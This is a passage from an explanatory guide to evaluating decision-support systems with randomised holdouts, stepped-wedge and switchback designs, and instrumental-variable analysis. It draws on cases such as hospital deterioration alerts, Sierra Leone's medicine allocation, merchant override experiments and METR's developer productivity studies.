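Something like this may have happened in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*. The system flagged 304 of 2,139 patients in the control phase and 365 of 2,263 in the intervention phase. Mortality among flagged patients fell from 22.0% to 17.3%, but the number who died fell only from 67 to 63. As a share of everyone on the wards, deaths of flagged patients fell by 11%, about half the 22% relative fall in mortality among flagged patients. With numbers this small, neither the fall in mortality nor the rise in flagging was statistically significant. Twice as many flagged patients in the intervention phase as in the control phase had a do-not-resuscitate order before their first notification, which suggests that some of them were sicker rather than healthier.

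The safest outcome is one that the system can't redefine, such as deaths among everyone admitted.

### Deterioration alerts at 11 hospitals

In July 2026, the journal *NEJM AI* published a study of an early-warning system at RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey. The system uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with the group's electronic health record, Epic. Every 15 minutes, the index scores each patient's risk from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. When a patient reaches the highest risk band, the system alerts a rapid response team. The study covers 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that mortality among these patients was 23.1% before the system was introduced and 18.6% afterwards, with 18% lower odds of death after adjustment for risk.

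This is a before-and-after comparison. The announcement gives no figures for hospitals without the system over the same period, so the estimate includes whatever else changed, like the 3.5 in the 40 stores.

Some accounts misreport the 18% reduction in odds as an 18% reduction in mortality. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, gives both versions in the same article. Odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, and the two measures diverge when deaths are common. If mortality starts at 23.1%, cutting the odds by 18% lowers it to about 19.8%, a 14% reduction. The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, so the adjustment removed about a quarter of the apparent improvement, presumably because the later patients were at somewhat lower risk to begin with.

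The announcement's figures also allow a rough check of whether extra rapid response visits could explain the drop in deaths. Teams attended 25.3% of high-risk patients' stays before the alerts and 37.5% after, or about 12 more per 100 stays. To account for the whole adjusted drop of 3.3 points, each extra visit would have had to prevent about 0.27 deaths. But only 23% of high-risk patients were dying before the alerts, so the extra visits would have had to go to patients at well above average risk and save nearly all of them. More likely, some of the benefit came from teams reaching other patients earlier, and some of the drop had nothing to do with the teams.

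Several things could explain the benefit. The researchers say it probably came from a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the health record and automatic notifications, so a hospital that only switches on the score shouldn't expect the same result. The hospital group also made other changes around the same time. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a June 2024 news item from an association of nurse leaders, mentions a separate sepsis alert and a new process for reviewing deaths. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* adds that the group was still moving its hospitals onto Epic and expected to finish in October 2024. The 20% drop in deaths that AONL reports covers the previous two years, when Covid became much less deadly for hospital patients everywhere.

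Changes in recording could also distort the comparison, because the score depends partly on what nurses enter. If staff check patients more often once the alerts exist, more people with a brief bad reading will cross the threshold of 60, and mortality above the threshold will fall. Pennic describes rules that suppress the alert for patients already in intensive care or receiving only comfort care. Counting only patients who triggered an alert would therefore drop many dying patients from the later group, so it is better to define high risk by the score, as the study did.

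The rollout allowed a stronger comparison. RWJBarnabas Health piloted the system at its main teaching hospital in New Brunswick before taking it to the other ten, so an evaluator could subtract the change at those ten during the pilot from the change at New Brunswick. But one hospital is a small sample for a study of deaths, and the group then rolled the system out quickly, leaving little time when any hospital was still without it.

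## Random assignment of sites and holdout groups

RWJBarnabas Health started its alerts at its main teaching hospital, which probably differed from the other ten in staff, equipment and patients. If the group had chosen the order at random and waited longer before adding each hospital, it would have been easier to separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of those differences.

The chain can draw 20 of its 40 stores at random to get the recommender and keep the other 20 as a holdout, which goes without the system for a time. The draw doesn't depend on whether a store has a good manager or a new housing estate nearby, so on average the two groups would sell the same without the system. The holdout's sales can therefore be used to estimate what the chosen stores would have sold without the recommender, which nobody can observe. Suppose the draw splits each type of store evenly.

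| | With the recommender | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 H stores each | 116 | 112 |
| 10 L stores each | 101 | 100 |
| Average | 108.5 | 106 |

The difference is 108.5 − 106 = 2.5, the true effect of deployment. The evaluator doesn't need compliance logs or assumptions about trends, or to know that there are two types of store.

A real draw might not split the stores so evenly. If it gave the recommender to 12 H stores and 8 L stores, those stores would average 110 and the holdout 104.8, for an estimate of 5.2. The opposite draw, with 8 H stores and 12 L stores, would give −0.2. Randomisation prevents systematic bias, and these two estimates average exactly 2.5. But the chain draws only once, and about a third of all possible draws are at least this uneven.

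The chain can use past sales to reduce the role of luck. It can stratify, which means sorting the stores by their earlier sales and drawing half of each group. In the example, the H stores sold 110 and the L stores 100, so stratifying would guarantee the even split. Huelden and colleagues did something similar before Zalando's first experiment on price overrides. They sorted groups of similar products by their revenue in the previous two weeks, put them into sets of 32, and drew 16 from each set. The evaluator can also subtract the baseline afterwards, which would change the unlucky estimate of 5.2 to 3.2. With random assignment, difference-in-differences mainly reduces noise, which is why Huelden and colleagues use it.

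### Keeping the stores that ignore the system

The lottery makes the groups comparable only if each store is analyzed in the group it was assigned to. An intention-to-treat analysis therefore compares all the stores assigned to receive the system with all the stores held out, regardless of what their managers then did.

Head office may want to exclude the L stores because they barely used the recommender. Dropping them from the group with the system raises the estimate to 116 − 106 = 10, four times the true effect. Only 4 of that is the system's effect on the H stores, and the other 6 is how much H stores outsell the average store without the system. Moving the L stores into the comparison group lowers the average of its 30 stores to 104.3 and raises the estimate to 11.7. Either change turns the experiment back into a compliance-stratified comparison. Dropping the holdout stores that would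 also have barely used the recommender would solve the problem, but the evaluator can't identify them because stores without the system have no compliance score.

A store also stays in its assigned group for the analysis if its manager refuses to install the software, or if it is in the holdout and its manager gets the recommended orders from a friend at another branch. Both cases make the two groups more alike, so the estimate will be smaller than the effect of having the system compared with not having it.

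### Drawing sites, people or decisions

The chain could hold out single decisions instead of whole stores, for example by hiding the recommendation for half of each store's orders. This would be much more precise. Suppose the 40 stores make 500 decisions each during the trial, and the outcome is whether the order sells before it goes off, which happens about half the time. That makes 20,000 decisions, but decisions in the same store share a manager and a set of customers, so they tend to turn out alike. The within-site correlation, ρ (rho), is the share of all the variation in outcomes that lies between sites. With *n* sites making *m* decisions each, a trial that randomises sites has the information of

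*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent decisions. If ρ is 0.05, that is 20,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.05), or about 770.

Collecting more data from the same stores barely helps. With 1,000 decisions per store the effective sample size rises to 785, and with unlimited data it never passes 40 / 0.05 = 800. Spreading the original 20,000 decisions over 80 stores would nearly double it, to about 1,490. With 20,000 independent decisions, the chain would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points. With 40 randomised stores, the improvement would have to be about 10 points for the same chance of detection. Adjusting for each store's past results would recover some of the lost information. If those results explained four fifths of the variation between stores, the trial would have as much information as more than 3,000 independent decisions.

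Randomising decisions within each store avoids the loss of precision, because each store then acts as its own comparison. But it assumes that seeing advice on one order doesn't change how a manager handles the next, which is often untrue. Randomising managers is a compromise, although two managers in one store share its shelves and presumably talk to each other. Randomising whole stores is less precise, but it keeps most of these influences inside one group. The chain should accept the lost precision unless it has good reason to think its managers treat each order separately.

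### How long to hold out

A permanent holdout costs the chain whatever the system would have earned in the held-out stores. With 20 stores held out, that is $50,000 a week. Holding out only 4 stores would cut the cost to $10,000 but make the standard error about two thirds larger. A small holdout makes more sense after an initial trial, to check whether the benefit lasts.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the system, in random order. For example, the chain could start ten stores each quarter, so that all 40 have it by the fourth. Managers accept this more readily because they know their turn will come. But the evaluator has to compare stores within the same quarter, because most of the data with the system comes from later quarters. If all sales were growing by 1 a quarter and the recommender had no effect, comparing all store-quarters with the system to all those without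 it would show an effect of about 1.3. The fourth quarter has no comparison group.

The chain could also switch the system on and off in the same stores, a design known as a switchback. This compares each store with itself, but the effects of one period can spill into the next. Suppose half of the benefit of good ordering comes in the same week and half a week later, from the stock left on the shelves. If the chain alternates weekly, the weeks with the system gain 1.25 from their own orders, the weeks without it gain 1.25 from the previous week's, and the estimated effect is zero. Switching every four weeks and ignoring the first week of each block would give the correct 2.5. Li, Wang and Wang raise the same concern about online shops in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025), because a customer may see a product under one algorithm and buy it under another.

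### Medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's government randomised the use of a system for allocating medicines before adopting it nationwide. Every quarter, the government sends free medicines for pregnant women and young children to health facilities. It used to divide them with a spreadsheet that district pharmacists often corrected by hand, and officials told Chung and colleagues that about 42% of facilities' requests went unfulfilled. The new system forecasts each facility's demand and divides the stock to minimise the expected shortage.

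In May 2023 the government used a randomised schedule to choose 5 of the 16 districts for the system's first allocation. Chung and colleagues compared 312 facilities in those districts with 746 in the other 11. Nobody records patients who leave without medicine, so the outcome is consumption, the amount of medicine that facilities hand out. Consumption and unmet demand add up to total demand, which the allocation doesn't affect. Any rise in consumption therefore means an equal fall in unmet demand, as long as facilities don't waste stock.

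Consumption rose by 19% in the five districts, as estimated with synthetic difference-in-differences. Chung and colleagues then repeated the analysis in several other ways.

| Analysis | Rise in consumption |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 19% |
| Ordinary difference-in-differences | 21% |
| Only neighbouring facilities within 15 km of a border between the two groups of districts | 21% |
| Comparison with products that the system did not allocate | 18% |
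| Missing records filled in, by three methods | 15% to 27% |
| Only products with similar rates of missing records in both groups | 18% |

The last two rows matter because records were missing unevenly between the two groups. After deployment, figures for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin were missing for 68% of comparison facilities but only 22% of facilities with the system.

Most of these checks reuse the same five districts, so they can't show whether those districts simply had a good quarter. The lottery assigned 16 districts, not 1,058 individual facilities, but Chung and colleagues calculate the standard error with a jackknife, which repeats the estimate while leaving out one facility at a time. Facilities in a district share roads, disease outbreaks and a pharmacist, so their consumption probably moves together. The estimate is 0.116 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.046,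 and it would lose significance at the 5% level if the true standard error were 29% larger. With about 66 facilities per district, the formula for the 40 stores implies that a within-district correlation of only about 0.01 would make it that much larger.

A more convincing test would estimate an "effect" for each of the 4,368 ways the lottery could have chosen 5 districts out of 16, and see how often it is as large as the estimate from the actual lottery. Chung and colleagues report that the two groups of districts did not differ significantly on 21 characteristics, but a comparison of 5 districts with 11 would miss fairly large differences. Two of the five were also so new that the data sources still treated them as part of older districts. Chung and colleagues gave them the characteristics of those older districts, both of which were in the comparison group.

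The government fixed the amounts for the 11 comparison districts first, and the system divided the remaining stock among the other five. This prevented interference. If the system had been able to move 10 boxes from a comparison district to one of its own, the gap between the two districts could have grown by 20 boxes without any more patients getting medicine. But fixing the amounts this way also made the result depend on how much stock remained. If the five districts would normally have received 30 of every 100 boxes and 33 remained, they would have had 10% more medicine to hand out, however well the system divided it. Chung and colleagues point out that the supplies of the two groups were independent, but that doesn't guarantee that the five districts got their usual share.

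The comparison with other products is the most useful check here, and it includes the nationwide rollout that began the next quarter, when the system divided the whole stock. It assumes that supplies of the two sets of products would have changed alike, which is uncertain in a country that depends on donors. The government made no allocation in the last quarter of 2023 because supplies had run short.

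The system probably improved access to medicines, and at $30 a month for the server, it would be worth having even if the gain were far smaller. The 19% figure is less certain than the close agreement between the checks suggests.

### Randomising the freedom to override

Once everyone has a system, an organisation can still randomise whether people may override it. The car-parts retailer whose merchants overrode most of the advice did this with its tool for suggesting which slow-selling parts to remove from stores' shelves. For 12 months, the retailer applied the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

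Kesavan and Kushwaha ran the experiment with the retailer and report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products early in their life cycle. The merchants often heard from suppliers which new parts were selling. The overall effect was negative because most car parts are mature or declining products.

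This design avoids the selection bias that comes from comparing products that merchants did and didn't override, because the merchants and their overrides are the same for both groups of stores.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain, covering 17,476 products and 24 merchants, had the opposite result. Merchants could change the demand forecast that went into the inventory algorithm, and *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that this raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. In the *Web Appendix to Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele show that about two thirds of the gain came from the tenth of products with the highest gross margins. The merchants' changes reduced profit on some low-margin products.

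This may be because the merchants in the later experiment supplied what they knew about demand and left the final decision to the algorithm. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so they can't establish this. But a company that finds overrides harmful should consider changing what people can override before forbidding overrides altogether.

Zalando's two experiments with blocking price overrides, described earlier, randomised products within countries. In the first, which covered only overrides forecast to do badly, the managers who proposed the prices didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't respond to it. Huelden and colleagues randomised clusters of similar products to stop customers from switching between a product whose override was blocked and a similar one in the other group. Over 15 days, blocking raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and increased profit by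 237%. The profit figure is a poor guide to the money involved, because half of these products had a negative or small baseline profit, and even a modest change is a large percentage of a small baseline.

The second experiment covered about five million combinations of product and country, but managers proposed their own prices for only about 7% of them. Across the whole sample, blocking overrides had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. Among the 7%, blocking reduced revenue by 38%, and the change in profit was not statistically significant. Managers proposed overrides in both groups, and the company then blocked them in one. Analysing only the 7% is therefore legitimate, unlike dropping non-compliers, as long as the blocking didn't affect which prices managers proposed.

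The chain could combine an override experiment with a holdout by splitting its stores into three groups with the same mix of H and L stores and locking the order quantities in one group.

| Group | Average sales | Difference from holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 106 | |
| System, managers may override | 108.5 | 2.5 |
| System, order quantities locked | 111 | 5 |

The second row gives the effect of deployment and the third gives the effect of full compliance. Neither estimate requires assuming that ignored recommendations are as good as followed ones. If the managers had been overriding only worthless advice, the locked stores would also have averaged 108.5.

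### People who refuse to go without

Randomisation works only if people accept their assignment. In METR's experiment with software developers, described earlier, some people refused to take part and others held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. The experiment covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in an earlier study, in the first half of 2025, which found that AI made tasks take 19% longer.

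Refusals before the draw change which stores the estimate describes, while dropouts after it can bias the estimate. Suppose the managers of ten H stores refuse to enter the chain's trial because they might lose the recommender. A fair draw among the remaining 10 H stores and 20 L stores will correctly estimate their average effect, which is 2.0, but the chain's average is 2.5. Now suppose all 40 stores take part, but five H managers in the holdout stop reporting their sales out of annoyance. The holdout's average falls from 106 to 104, and the estimate rises to 4.5, which isn't the effect in any group of stores.

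METR's experiment had both problems. The held-back tasks were never randomized, so leaving them out affects only which tasks the estimate describes. But some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, the measured average time without AI is too short, which makes AI look less useful than it was.

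In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to estimate how much the missing tasks might change the result. AI shortened tasks by 6% across the whole sample, and by 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted that it would save at least an hour. If half of the developers and tasks were missing, and they resembled those that gained most in the data, AI would have shortened tasks by about 20% overall. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large speed-up, and AI's actual effect on the missing tasks can't be calculated because nobody recorded them.

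METR considered randomising developers instead, so that each would use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of them would refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise. METR has since tried other approaches, including a survey in which it asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI (METR, 2026). A survey needs no holdout, but developers' own estimates of their speed-up were unreliable in METR's first study.

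*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment that METR piloted in November 2026, in which every participant had access to AI. Participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the value of a newer model over an older one, which may be all that an evaluator can measure once people won't give up AI. A chain whose managers already depend on the recommender could likewise compare two versions of it. To measure the value of the recommender itself, the chain should run the holdout early, before managers depend on it.

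### Habits that form during the trial

People change how they use a system as they get used to it, which can bias a trial that randomises individual decisions. Suppose each store gets 100 recommendations a week, and each one the manager follows adds $50. When managers see all 100, they tire of them and follow half, which adds $2,500 a week. If a trial hides 50, managers tire less and follow 70% of the rest. Each recommendation shown then adds $35 on average, so the evaluator expects full deployment to add $3,500 a week. Learning can instead make the trial underestimate the effect, if managers pick up good habits from the advice and use them on orders without it.

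Wang and Baiocchi show that randomising decisions gives biased estimates when people grow over-reliant on the advice, become fatigued, or gradually learn when to trust it. Randomising people for the whole trial does estimate the effect of deployment, and needs fewer people. But it can't separate the effect of first seeing the advice from the effect after months of use.

They propose a "stepped double wedge", in which some people always have the system, some never do, some start at staggered times and others stop at staggered times. The table shows a simple version with four groups of stores that have the same mix of managers. The sales figures are invented and include the loss of skill imagined earlier.

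| Group | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Sales in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never has the system | Off | Off | Off | 106 |
| Always has it | On | On | On | 108.5 |
| Starts late | Off | Off | On | 107.5 |
| Stops early | On | On | Off | 105 |

The late starters show an immediate effect of 107.5 − 106 = 1.5. The stores that always had the system sell 1 more than the late starters, a difference Wang and Baiocchi call the habituation effect. The two add up to the effect of deployment, 2.5. The stores that stop early show the skilling effect of −1.

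Learning this requires dividing the stores into four groups instead of two, which makes every estimate noisier. The design is probably too ambitious for 40 stores. It suits a hospital group with hundreds of doctors better. Wang and Baiocchi derive how many people to put in each group, assuming that the algorithm doesn't change during the trial. That assumption didn't hold in Sierra Leone, where the system was retrained on new data every quarter.

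### When one group's treatment reaches the other

A lottery doesn't stop sites from affecting one another. Suppose the stores with the recommender gain 2.5 each, of which 0.5 comes from customers who used to shop at a held-out store nearby. The holdout then averages 105.5 and the estimate is 3.0. If every store had the system, there would be no held-out stores to take customers from, and the gain would be 2.0. The chain can reduce this error by randomising whole towns, but the estimate is then less precise because there are fewer units.

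Experiments on recommenders that learn can suffer from a less visible kind of interference. Online platforms often compare two algorithms by randomising users between them, while training both on everybody's data. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and Peng (2023) call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" and report finding it in a large experiment on a working recommender. According to Li, Wang and Wang, the new algorithm in that experiment showed its users more content that had been published recently. Users of the old algorithm also began to consume more of this content, because the old algorithm was learning from the new one's users.

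Sharing data between the algorithms in an experiment can make the worse one win. Suppose algorithm A always recommends the product that has sold best so far, and algorithm B spends a tenth of its recommendations trying out others. On its own, A keeps recommending a decent product that earns 10 per recommendation. B finds a better one that earns 12, and its trials earn 6, so it averages 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 6 = 11.4. If they share data, A can recommend the better product without running any trials, and earns 12. The experiment favours A by 0.6, but a company that then gave A to everyone would eventually earn 1.4 less per recommendation than with B, because it would no longer be trying out other products.

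Li, Wang and Wang prove more generally that sharing data reverses the result when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too little, but not when it explores too much. They also suggest a check that companies can make during a typical software launch, as they increase a new version's share of users in steps. If overall performance falls as the apparent winner's share grows, the experiment has probably picked the wrong version.

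Giving each algorithm its own data removes the bias, but each learns from fewer examples, and the company has to train and store separate models. Brennan and colleagues compared three similar designs, including one that randomises clusters of users, and found that each reduced the bias but introduced other problems.

A good algorithm can look weak in a small test. Zheng and Zhao (2025) describe this at the games platform Roblox in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*. A new format for thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise each game, made no significant difference in randomised tests before launch, but the company measured a gain afterwards. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators redesigned their thumbnails once the format was everywhere, which they had little reason to do while few users could see it. Several changes to the ranking algorithm also did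 better after launch than in tests. The later measurements may be less reliable than the tests, because a full launch leaves no group without the change. Zheng and Zhao recommend pausing the rollout when half of the users have the new version, because the comparison is still randomised and the new version has enough users to affect what creators do.

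## Using assignment as an instrument for use

The chain learns from the lottery that giving a store the recommender adds 2.5 a week to its sales. It may also want to know how much following the advice adds to sales. Comparing managers who follow the advice with managers who don't would bring back the selection bias that the lottery removed. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using the lottery as an instrument, meaning something that shifts use of the system and affects the outcome only through that use.

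### From 2.5 to 5

Take the even draw, with ten H stores and ten L stores in each group. If τ is again the effect of full compliance, a store that follows a share *D* of the advice sells

Y = Y(0) + *D* × τ

The evaluator averages this over the stores with the system and over the holdout, then subtracts. Because the draw was random, the average of Y(0) is the same in both groups, apart from luck, and cancels out. That leaves

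difference in sales = difference in compliance × τ

Stores with the system sell 2.5 more than the holdout stores. They follow 50% of the advice on average, and the holdout stores follow none, so 2.5 = 0.5 × τ. This gives τ = 5, the true value. Dividing the sales gap between H and L stores by their gap in compliance would have given 15 / 0.6 = 25.

Statisticians call this ratio the Wald estimator, and economists call its denominator the first stage. To adjust for store characteristics, evaluators usually use two-stage least squares, which first predicts each store's compliance from its assignment and then relates sales to the predicted compliance. The arithmetic goes back at least to Howard Bloom's work on social experiments in which some people offered a place never turned up. *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026) lists that work among the roots of the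 method.

The denominator is the *change* in compliance, which can be much smaller than the compliance score. In the earlier version of the example where H managers have good instincts, the system adds 1 to each store's sales. Stores with the system match 50% of recommendations on average, but holdout stores would match 30% without seeing them. The right ratio is 1 / (0.5 − 0.3) = 5. An evaluator who assumed zero compliance in the holdout would get 1 / 0.5 = 2. To find the 30%, the chain has to run the recommender for the holdout stores without showing anyone its output, and count how often managers make the recommended decision.

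### Conditions for dividing

Random assignment ensures that the numerator is valid, but the division requires further conditions. The first is relevance, which means that assignment has to change compliance by a reasonable amount. Suppose the 2.5 has a standard error of 1. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the standard error to about 2. If managers followed only 5% of the advice, the standard error of the ratio would be about 20, and the chain would learn almost nothing from it. Della Penna proposes an algorithm that reports wide intervals until the data establish that recommendations change what people do, and only then divides.

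The ratio is the effect of assignment in different units, so it adds no evidence that the system works. If the effect of assignment is indistinguishable from zero, the ratio is too.

Assignment must also never lead anyone to reject a recommended action they would otherwise have taken. Suppose a manager receives 100 recommended orders and places 60 of them only because of the advice, and each adds $50 of sales. Out of irritation, the manager refuses 10 others that they would have placed without the advice, and each refusal loses $300. The gains and losses are both $3,000, so the effect of assignment and the ratio are both zero, even though all 70 orders were worth placing.

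Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, showed that a valid instrument isn't enough to identify any meaningful average effect. An evaluator also needs a condition on how the instrument changes behaviour, usually that it moves everybody in the same direction or not at all. Dividing the effect of assignment on the outcome by its effect on use then gives the average effect among compliers, the people who use the system only if assigned to it. People who would always use it and people who never would don't affect the result, because assignment doesn't change whether they use it.

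This result requires a yes-or-no treatment, such as placing an order. Compliance with a stream of advice varies by degree, and *Two stage least squares estimation of average causal effects* covers that case. The ratio then averages the benefit of each extra bit of compliance over the range the stores cover, and it can be a poor guide to the effect of full compliance. Suppose a store gains 4 from following the first 20% of the advice and only 1 more from following the rest. L stores, at 20% compliance, gain 4, and H stores, at 80%, gain 4.75. The average effect of assignment is 4.375, and dividing it by the average compliance of 50% gives a ratio of 8.75. Following every recommendation would add only 5.

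### When the rollout brings more than advice

The exclusion restriction is the assumption that assignment affects sales only by changing compliance. It can fail because stores seldom receive software alone. Suppose every store assigned the recommender also gets a day of training in stock management, which adds 1 to its sales however much advice the manager follows. The effect of assignment rises to 3.5 and the ratio becomes 3.5 / 0.5 = 7, although the effect of the advice is still 5.

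The error is the direct effect divided by the first stage, so it grows as compliance falls. If stores followed only 10% of the advice, the advice would add 0.5, the training would still add 1, and the ratio would be 1.5 / 0.1 = 15. The effect of deployment, 3.5, needs no exclusion restriction because it is what the chain gains from handing out the software and the training together. This is one reason to report it first.

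Exclusion can also fail when advice affects decisions that don't follow it, for example when a manager overrides a recommendation but still moves the order towards it. The customer-support assistant may be another case. Dividing its average gain of 15% by the 38% of suggestions that agents followed implies that an agent who followed every suggestion would gain about 39%. But the least compliant agents still gained about 10%, so some of the benefit probably didn't depend on following suggestions.

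A chain can test for a direct effect if it has stores where nobody could have followed the advice. Suppose a few stores have no network connection, and head office knows this before the draw. Managers of those assigned the system get the training but never see a recommendation. If their stores sell more than the unconnected stores in the holdout, the rollout affects sales through something other than the advice. The test is weak if there are few such stores, and training may work differently there than in connected stores.

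### Keen stores weigh more

So far the gain from full compliance has been 5 in every store. In the table, compliance stays at 80% in the H stores and 20% in the L stores, but the gain from full compliance changes in each group.

| Full compliance worth (H, L) | Gain from having the system (H, L) | Effect of assignment | Ratio | Plain average of full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 4, 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
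| 6, 1 | 4.8, 0.2 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 4, 9 | 3.2, 1.8 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.5 |

The chain's effect of assignment, first stage and ratio are the same in every row, but its gain from locking the order quantities differs. Judging by the ratio, locking would raise the system's effect from 2.5 to 5. The effect would rise to only 3.5 in the middle row, and to 6.5 in the bottom row.

Reardon and Raudenbush (2013), in *Under What Assumptions Do Site-by-Treatment Instruments Identify Average Causal Effects?*, give the general formula:

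ratio = average effect of full compliance + Cov(compliance, effect) / average compliance

The covariance is positive when the stores that comply more also gain more from complying. In the middle row it is 0.75, so the ratio is 3.5 + 0.75 / 0.5 = 5. The H stores account for 80% of the compliance, so they get 80% of the weight. Reardon and Raudenbush call this a compliance-weighted average and find it unsatisfying, since evaluators usually want the plain average.

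They expect a positive covariance to be common, because people who know they will benefit have a reason to comply. But the covariance can also be negative, as in the bottom row. Managers caught in the "compliance trap" with automatic reordering complied least when following the algorithm would have helped most.

Oprescu, Cho and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Adaptive Experimentation with Non-Compliance*, recover the plain average by adding the assumption that, among units with the same recorded traits, the size of the effect is unrelated to who complies. The evaluator can then calculate a ratio for each group of similar units and average the ratios. In the middle row, the ratios are 4.8 / 0.8 = 6 for the H stores and 0.2 / 0.2 = 1 for the L stores, which average 3.5. This works if the recorded traits separate the two kinds of store. But it reduces precision, because dividing by 0.2 multiplies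 the standard error of the L stores' estimate by five.

Even the plain average isn't enough to decide whether to take the decision away from managers. In an extreme case given by Della Penna, one of two treatments is right for each patient, with equal odds, and the clinician can see which but the system can't. A recommendation to use clinical judgement leads to the right treatment every time, while any fixed rule is right half the time. Della Penna argues that an organisation should first decide what it will deploy. If it will keep giving advice that people may override, the relevant effect is that of the advice as people use it. If it plans to control the decision directly, the effect of the treatment itself matters more.

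### A separate lottery in each region

A trial that repeats the same lottery in several places gives an effect and a first stage for each place, which may offer a way to repair a broken exclusion restriction. Suppose all the H stores are in the north and all the L stores are in the south, the chain draws lots within each region, and the system comes with the training worth 1.

| Region | Compliance | Effect of assignment, with training | Effect of assignment, no training, advice worth 6 and 1 |
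|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.8 | 5 | 4.8 |
| South | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Slope of the line through both | | 5 | 7.7 |
| Value of the line at zero compliance | | 1 | −1.3 |

In the middle column, the slope of the line through the two regions is exactly the value of the advice, and the line's height at zero compliance is exactly the value of the training. In the right-hand column nobody gets any training, but by the same calculation training appears to lower sales by 1.3 and full compliance appears to be worth 7.7, which is more than it is worth in either region.

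The method fails there because the region that complies more also gains more from each piece of advice. Reardon and Raudenbush derive nine assumptions for designs like this, which researchers have used to separate several effects of one programme. One study, for example, used an experiment that gave families in five US cities vouchers to move. It separated the effect of living in a less poor neighbourhood from the effect of using the voucher. One of the nine assumptions is that a site's compliance is independent of its effects. Another is that the channels don't influence one another, which training would probably violate, since managers who understand the recommender are likely to follow it more. Evaluators can't check either assumption from the data, so Reardon and Raudenbush conclude that the method needs strong theory behind it, which a chain with two regions and a training day doesn't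 have.

### Why Sierra Leone's complier effect is so large

Chung and colleagues ran an instrumental-variable analysis of the Sierra Leone trial, using the government's random choice of districts as the instrument. They measured compliance by comparing the recommendations with pharmacists' allocation documents and warehouse invoices. Compliance in the five districts ranged from 0.89 in Pujehun to 1 in Tonkolili. Chung and colleagues think the lower compliance in Pujehun and Kono came from logistical and communication problems, which the government soon resolved.

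| Estimate | Result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| First stage: effect of assignment on compliance | 0.887 | 0.016 |
| Ordinary regression of consumption on compliance | 0.075 | 0.023 |
| Instrumental-variable estimate | 0.115 | 0.038 |

The last two rows are in standard deviations of consumption. Multiplying the instrumental-variable estimate by the first stage gives an implied effect of assignment of 0.102, a little below the 0.116 from the main analysis, which used a different method.

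Chung and colleagues convert the 0.115 into a gain of 37% among compliers. As explained earlier, that figure is high mainly because of the conversion, not because of the adjustment for compliance. The conversion uses a separate calculation for each product:

percentage rise = 100 × 0.115 × standard deviation of the product's consumption / its average consumption

| Product | Average monthly use per facility | Standard deviation | Implied rise |
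|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol 500 mg, tablets | 562 | 636 | 13% |
| Zinc sulphate, tablets | 221 | 460 | 24% |
| Oxytocin, ampoules | 19.6 | 86.7 | 51% |
| Salbutamol, inhalers | 1.5 | 14.3 | 109% |

The conversion assumes that consumption of every product rose by the same 0.115 standard deviations. For salbutamol, this means 1.6 extra inhalers a month at a facility that usually hands out 1.5. The simple average increase over all 36 products is 37%, but this gives salbutamol as much weight as paracetamol. Weighting each product by the number of units handed out gives about 20%. This weighting counts a tablet the same as an inhaler, but the result is close to the 19% to 21% from the other analyses, so the 37% is best ignored.

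No district can score above 1 on compliance, so a first stage of 0.887 means the measure must count the comparison districts as hardly complying at all. Their pharmacists never saw a recommendation, but their allocations must have overlapped with what the system would have recommended, probably by a lot. The 0.115 estimate is therefore best read as the effect of replacing the old allocation with the system's.

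Chung and colleagues defend the exclusion restriction by pointing out that patients and facility staff didn't know about the deployment, and that assignment wouldn't change deliveries unless a district adopted the recommended allocation. This is mostly persuasive, but assignment could affect the outcome in a few other ways. The team ran two training sessions for policymakers and frontline workers, and the system's lists of which warehouse to collect each batch from could help even a district that changed the recommended amounts. The amount of stock left over for the five districts, discussed earlier, would also affect consumption regardless of compliance. Because compliance was almost complete, dividing by the first stage magnifies these errors by only about 13%.

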